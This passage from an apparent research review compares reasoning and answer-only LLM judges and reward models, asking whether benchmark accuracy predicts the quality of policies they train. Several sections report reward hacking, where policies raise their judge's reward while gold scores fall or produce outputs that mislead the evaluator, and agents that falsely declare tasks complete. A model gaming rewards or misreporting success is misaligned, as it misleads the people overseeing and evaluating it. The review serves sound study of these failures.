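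The paper's ablations, which change one part of BR-RM at a time, are more informative about reasoning than the comparison between developers' models. BR-RM first picks a few criteria that matter for the pair and notes possible problems, then uses those notes to evaluate the answers again. When the researchers stopped penalizing badly formatted output, the model learned to skip the reasoning and give only a verdict, and its accuracy fell. Accuracy peaked with two rounds of reasoning and declined with three and four, perhaps because the model began to flag errors that weren't there.

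Higher accuracy also required much more time per judgment. On the same hardware, BR-RM-Qwen-8B took 9.5 seconds, while the 70B scalar model took 0.25 seconds.

### Reasoning switched on and off in the same model

Some models can answer with or without a reasoning phase, and comparing the two modes of one model avoids most of the differences that complicate comparisons between models. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested three small Qwen3 models in both modes as judges, without training them for the task. They used the same prompt in both modes and showed every RewardBench pair in both orders. The table gives accuracy in percent.

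| Model | Reasoning phase | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | Off | 64.0 | 44.5 | 47.8 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | On | 83.0 | 46.6 | 48.1 | 70.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Off | 86.5 | 46.6 | 71.6 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | On | 93.0 | 60.1 | 71.7 | 86.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | Off | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | On | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 |

Reasoning added about ten points on average at every size. For the 4B model, it less than doubled the computation, while putting seven worked examples in the prompt multiplied computation by eight and added only 4.5 points. When the researchers padded the worse answer with extra words, that model's verdicts were consistent 83.5% of the time with reasoning, compared with 73.9% without it. But reasoning could not make up for a lack of basic ability in the smallest model, which scored below 50% on Chat Hard and Safety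 in both modes.

The gains are largest in mathematics and code and, for the two bigger models, in Chat Hard. Safety barely changes. A written list of safety criteria helped the 4B model more, raising its Safety score to 95.3% with the reasoning phase off. This makes it less likely that STaR-DPO led on Safety because of reasoning itself, and more likely that it had preserved a skill Llama already had.

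Jayarao and colleagues did not train their judges on preferences. Such training can close much of this kind of gap, as it did for Mahan and colleagues' answer-only judge, so a Qwen3 model trained to judge without reasoning might do much better than one that merely has its reasoning phase switched off.

The benefit of extra reasoning also seems to shrink as judges get stronger. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 27 models on a different task, which was to decide from screenshots and a record of actions whether an AI agent had completed a job on a computer or phone. People had labeled all 1,019 attempts. Among the judges tested with more thinking, the weakest gained a few points and the strongest gained almost nothing. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort produced steady but small gains.

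The strongest judges still had room to improve. Claude Opus 4.8, the most accurate, was right 89.7% of the time overall and 69.7% of the time on a harder subset. But Sun and colleagues varied only how much the strongest models reasoned and never switched their reasoning off. The prompt also asked every judge for a brief explanation before its verdict. The result therefore shows that a strong judge gains little from reasoning longer, but how much accuracy it would lose without any reasoning remains untested.

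Longer reasoning may have helped so little because of the kind of mistake the judges made. About two-thirds of their errors came from accepting an unfinished task as complete. The judges relied more on the agent's written account than on the screenshots, so an agent that wrongly declared success could mislead them, and thinking longer about a false account doesn't necessarily reveal the error.

Training on that weakness helped much more. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on about 97,000 explained judgments, keeping only cases on which several strong judges agreed. They then trained it with GRPO on about 3,100 further cases, most of them failed attempts that looked like successes. Accuracy rose from 76.7% to 86.1% overall and from 39.4% to 60.2% on the harder subset. The original and trained models both wrote a short explanation before the verdict, so the gain came from the training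 and not from adding a reasoning step.

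## Whether a more accurate judge trains a better policy

A benchmark like RewardBench tests a judge on a fixed set of response pairs. In policy training, the pairs come from the policy, and each update moves its responses further from the judge's training data. The updates also favor whatever the judge scores highly, including responses it scores highly by mistake, so an error that is rare on a benchmark can become common during training. Mahan and colleagues trained no policies, but they thought their results on unfamiliar data made generative judges promising against reward hacking.

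### How equally accurate judges can train different policies

Raychev and colleagues show with a short calculation why accuracy alone can't settle the matter. In DPO, let $\Delta$ be the policy's log-probability margin between the better and the worse response, measured against the reference model. The loss is $\ell_{\text{right}} = -\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$ if the judge labels the pair correctly and $\ell_{\text{wrong}} = -\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ if it swaps them. The gradients of the two losses differ by

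$$\nabla \ell_{\text{wrong}} - \nabla \ell_{\text{right}} = \beta \nabla \Delta$$

The effect of a judge's mistake on a pair of responses depends on how strongly, and in what direction, that pair moves the policy. Two judges that are each wrong on 20% of pairs can therefore train quite different policies if they are wrong on different pairs.

Some mistakes do no harm, and a few even help. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyzed policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes GRPO. In the simplest version of their model, the logit of a response $y$, which determines its probability $\pi(y)$, changes at the rate

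$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. A wrong reward for a response that the policy almost never produces hardly matters. But suppose that a mediocre response has probability 0.5 and reward 0.6, the best response has probability 0.01 and reward 1, and the average is 0.4. The mediocre response's logit grows at a rate of 0.1 and the best one's at 0.006, so the policy can get stuck on mediocre answers. A judge that wrongly gave the mediocre response a reward of 0 would lower the average to 0.1, and the policy would start to move away from it.

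This theory covers a single prompt and a much simplified policy. Shang and colleagues used it to design accuracy measures that account for how harmful each mistake is. These usually predicted the quality of real trained policies better than plain accuracy, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) concludes that high accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for training a good policy. Accuracy is a better guide when a reward model only has to pick the best of several outputs. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a reward model's vulnerability to hacking mattered more than its RewardBench score. A policy trained with a 7B reward model raised its reward largely by writing longer answers, while answer lengths stayed much more stable with a 72B reward model.

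*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example for generative judges. It compared RRM-32B, which was trained to reason about preferences, with Qwen3-14B, which had no such training. The two judges scored within a point of each other on three benchmarks. When each was used to train the same 8B policy, the reward rose steadily in both cases. On separate tests, the policy's performance kept improving with Qwen3-14B but collapsed with RRM-32B.

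Lai and colleagues suspect that the cause was correct verdicts reached for bad reasons, such as preferring a comforting reply for its bullet points rather than its empathy. A policy can exploit a preference for bullet points. They used Gemini 3 Pro to check each judge's reasons against reference explanations. On one benchmark, the reasons behind 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts and 40% of Qwen3-14B's failed this check. The two judges also differ in size and training, so comparing them can't isolate the cause.

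### Answer-only judges ahead in creative writing

In October 2026, Raychev and colleagues tested whether a reasoning judge's higher accuracy leads to a better policy. They used creative writing, which has no answer key, and built every judge and policy from Qwen3 models.

They first trained a 32B answer-only judge on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, using readers' votes as labels. This judge was their gold evaluator, a stronger model used in place of people as the standard in an experiment. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used it to relabel about 21,800 further pairs and trained smaller judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on the results. At each size, they trained an answer-only judge directly on the labels and a reasoning judge with GRPO.

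The researchers then used the judges to train policies with online DPO, which draws new pairs from the current policy at every step. The policy wrote two stories per prompt, the judge compared them in both orders, and the researchers dropped pairs where its two verdicts conflicted. Every ten steps, the gold evaluator compared the policy's stories with those of other policies and earlier versions. The researchers converted these verdicts into Elo ratings, a Bradley–Terry scale on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison.

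On the fixed test pairs, the reasoning judges were more accurate at every size. GRPO was important to that result. It improved a 4B judge far more than STaR did, and far more than imitating the reasoning of an untrained 32B model, which brought accuracy only to 64.7%.

In policy training the order usually reversed, and the policy trained with the answer-only judge did better than the one trained with the reasoning judge. The table compares the best version of each policy and gives the first policy's lead in Elo points under the gold evaluator.

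| Policy | Judge | Lead of answer-only | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The answer-only judge trained the better policy in seven of the eight settings, and in five of them the interval for its lead excludes zero. The average lead of 126 points means the gold evaluator would prefer the answer-only judge's policy about 67% of the time. The intervals cover only uncertainty in the ratings. Each setting had one training run per judge, so a repeat could give a different result.

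The policies trained by reasoning judges also declined more after their peak, by an average of 130 points compared with 60 for the other policies. One run with a 4B judge and a 4B policy showed the usual pattern of reward hacking. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating under its own reasoning judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 502.

Even among versions of one reasoning judge, the more accurate one could train a worse policy. A 4B judge was 79.2% accurate after 250 steps of GRPO and 82.3% accurate after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better policy. The trained reasoning judge produced a worse policy than the trained answer-only judge, though reasoning itself may not be the cause. Among untrained 4B judges, the one that reasoned produced the policy with the higher peak, at 542 points against 476.

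It is less clear how well this reflects the quality of the writing. With a 4B policy and a 4B judge, 94% of the stories from the best policy trained with the answer-only judge opened with the same line, yet the gold evaluator rated them highly. Raychev and colleagues also used a different model, the 235B version of Qwen3, to compare stories from two of the settings. It preferred the answer-only judge's policy in 42 of 80 comparisons, nearly an even split. That is too few comparisons to confirm or refute the gold evaluator's ranking.

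### Reasoning judges ahead under a reasoning evaluator

Seven months earlier, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had reached the opposite result in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold evaluator was gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. It scored responses to general instructions one at a time, from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained Qwen3 judges to predict those scores. The answer-only judges learned from the scores alone. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold evaluator's written reasoning (distillation), then trained further with GRPO. Each judge supplied the rewards for training three policies with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps.

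All the policies trained with answer-only judges ended in severe reward hacking, earning nearly the maximum reward from their own judge while their gold scores fell. Larger judges only delayed this, and a penalty for moving away from the starting policy didn't prevent it. With 4B and 8B reasoning judges, gold scores kept rising until the end of training, but the high scores came from outputs that misled the gold evaluator, not from better answers.

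The next table shows each judge's agreement with the gold evaluator on a fixed test set, along with the result of training policies with that judge. Agreement is scaled so that 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Judge | Agreement | Gold scores of its policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, answer-only | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, answer-only, with written criteria | 89.7 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning, GRPO only | 85.1 | Stayed low |
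| 8B, reasoning, GRPO only | 86.0 | Stayed low |
| 4B, reasoning, distillation and GRPO | 85.9 | Rose |
| 8B, reasoning, distillation and GRPO | 89.3 | Rose |

Static accuracy is again a poor predictor of policy quality. The 4B distilled judge agreed with the gold evaluator less often than either 14B judge did, yet its policies scored far higher. Its agreement rate was less than a point above that of the 4B judge trained without distillation, whose policies hacked their rewards much as those of the answer-only judges did. Written criteria from the gold evaluator improved the 14B judge's agreement but didn't help its policies. The successful judges had all been trained on the gold evaluator's own reasoning.

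### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in subject and training method. Whether a judge scores single responses or compares pairs is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because Liu and colleagues also trained a policy with pairwise judges and again found that the reasoning judge did better.

Two other differences look more important, although neither study tested this interpretation. One is distillation. Raychev and colleagues trained the reasoning judges in their policy experiments with GRPO on verdicts alone, and their gold evaluator wrote no reasoning for the judges to imitate. These judges resemble the GRPO-only judges in the table above, which did no better than answer-only judges, so the two studies agree on this point.

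The *R-Align* experiments suggest why training a judge on verdicts alone might fall short. When Lai and colleagues trained a 14B judge on verdicts alone, its accuracy on one benchmark rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with bad reasons also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. Rewarding the judge only when its reasons also matched a reference explanation cut that share to 29.2%, and judges trained this way produced better policies. For an 8B judge trained on verdicts alone, the share did not rise on the same benchmark.

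The other difference is the format of the gold evaluator. In each study, the winning judges had the same format as the evaluator that rated their policies. A judge that works like the evaluator may make the same errors, and a policy that exploits them would score well with both. Raychev and colleagues raise the related possibility that their answer-only judges and answer-only gold evaluator shared preferences from their original Qwen3 models. A shared format can't be enough for a judge to succeed, since the GRPO-only judges in the other study reasoned like their evaluator and still failed. But it could help explain why reasoning judges fell behind in creative writing, which the lack of distillation alone would not explain.

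### Generative and Bradley–Terry models in policy training

Neither study included a Bradley–Terry model, the baseline in Mahan et al. (2024). Wang, Zhu and colleagues made that comparison in *RRC* (August 2026). They trained scalar and generative models on the same 40,500 human preferences, though the generative models also learned from the annotators' written explanations. The generative model ranked responses much better on two benchmarks, but most of that advantage disappeared when both kinds of model supplied rewards for GRPO.

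The table shows results for an 8B policy trained with 8B reward models. The AlpacaEval2 score is the percentage of the policy's answers that a language-model judge preferred to GPT-4's, and the MATH score is the percentage of competition problems the policy solved.

| Reward | AlpacaEval2 | MATH | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 27.4 | 38.8 | — |
| Scalar score | 33.2 | 42.0 | 8.2 |
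| Generative, token probability | 35.8 | 41.2 | 10.5 |
| Generative, ranking within the group | 38.7 | 46.4 | 13.2 |
| Generative, ranking against fixed answers | 39.4 | 47.8 | 10.6 |
| The same, with eight votes per comparison | 41.3 | 48.6 | 11.8 |

Wang and colleagues blame the way developers turn a generative judge's verdict into a number. The reward is usually the probability the judge assigns to the token that marks a response as better than a reference answer. Once the judge has written out its reasoning, the verdict is practically decided, so that probability is close to 0 or 1. In a related model that graded single responses, only 11.7% of the probabilities fell between 0.1 and 0.9.

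Suppose the policy writes eight answers, and the judge gives six a probability of 0.99 and two a probability of 0.01. GRPO assigns all six the same weight, about 0.58, even if one is excellent and the others are barely acceptable. The judge could have distinguished them, but the reward doesn't reflect their difference in quality.

Their solution uses the judge only to compare each pair of the eight answers, and an answer earns 0.1 for every win. If the verdicts are consistent, the rewards run from 0 to 0.7, and GRPO gives the best answer a weight of about 1.53, the second best 1.09 and the worst −1.53. If the verdicts form a cycle, the method settles the pairs with the clearest majority of votes first and ignores any later verdict that would contradict them. *EnGRICH* (2026) also ranks a group's answers by tournament, with rewards spaced evenly from 1 for the best to 0 for the worst.

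A second version compares each answer with a fixed set of answers prepared in advance. Wang and colleagues present this as a way to reduce the number of comparisons, but it does so only when the fixed set is less than about half the size of the group. Their main runs used eight answers in the group and eight in the fixed set. That takes 64 comparisons, while comparing every pair within the group takes 28, so the shorter training time must have another cause.

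Extra judging doesn't explain the improvement. With 3B reward models and the same number of judgments, token probabilities reached at most 32.8% on AlpacaEval2, while ranking within the group reached 36.4%. The gains on MATH are also reassuring, because its answers are checkable, so a policy can't raise its score by misleading a judge. But the experiment never converted the scalar model's scores into ranks, so some of the benefit could come from rank-based rewards in general. The study still supports an advantage for generative models in policy training, provided that the reward preserves their comparisons.

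### The cost of reasoning during training

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, an 8B reasoning judge used an average of 982 tokens per judgment at high reasoning effort, 200 at medium and 43 at low. Judging with less effort took less compute, but the policies trained this way did worse under the gold evaluator, and reward hacking was most severe at low effort. By default, the reasoning judges ran on 32 A100 GPUs, the same number used to train the policy.

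Pairwise judging adds to this because it takes many more judgments. Liu and colleagues found that training with a pairwise judge took roughly six times as long on the same hardware, so they ran no larger pairwise experiments. To avoid the extra judgments, *IRPM* (2026) uses preference pairs to train a generative judge that scores one response at a time.

Training time increased much less for Wang and colleagues, who ran eight copies of the judge in parallel and overlapped judging with policy updates. Their best method took 11.8 hours, 44% longer than the scalar model, and scored eight points higher on AlpacaEval2.
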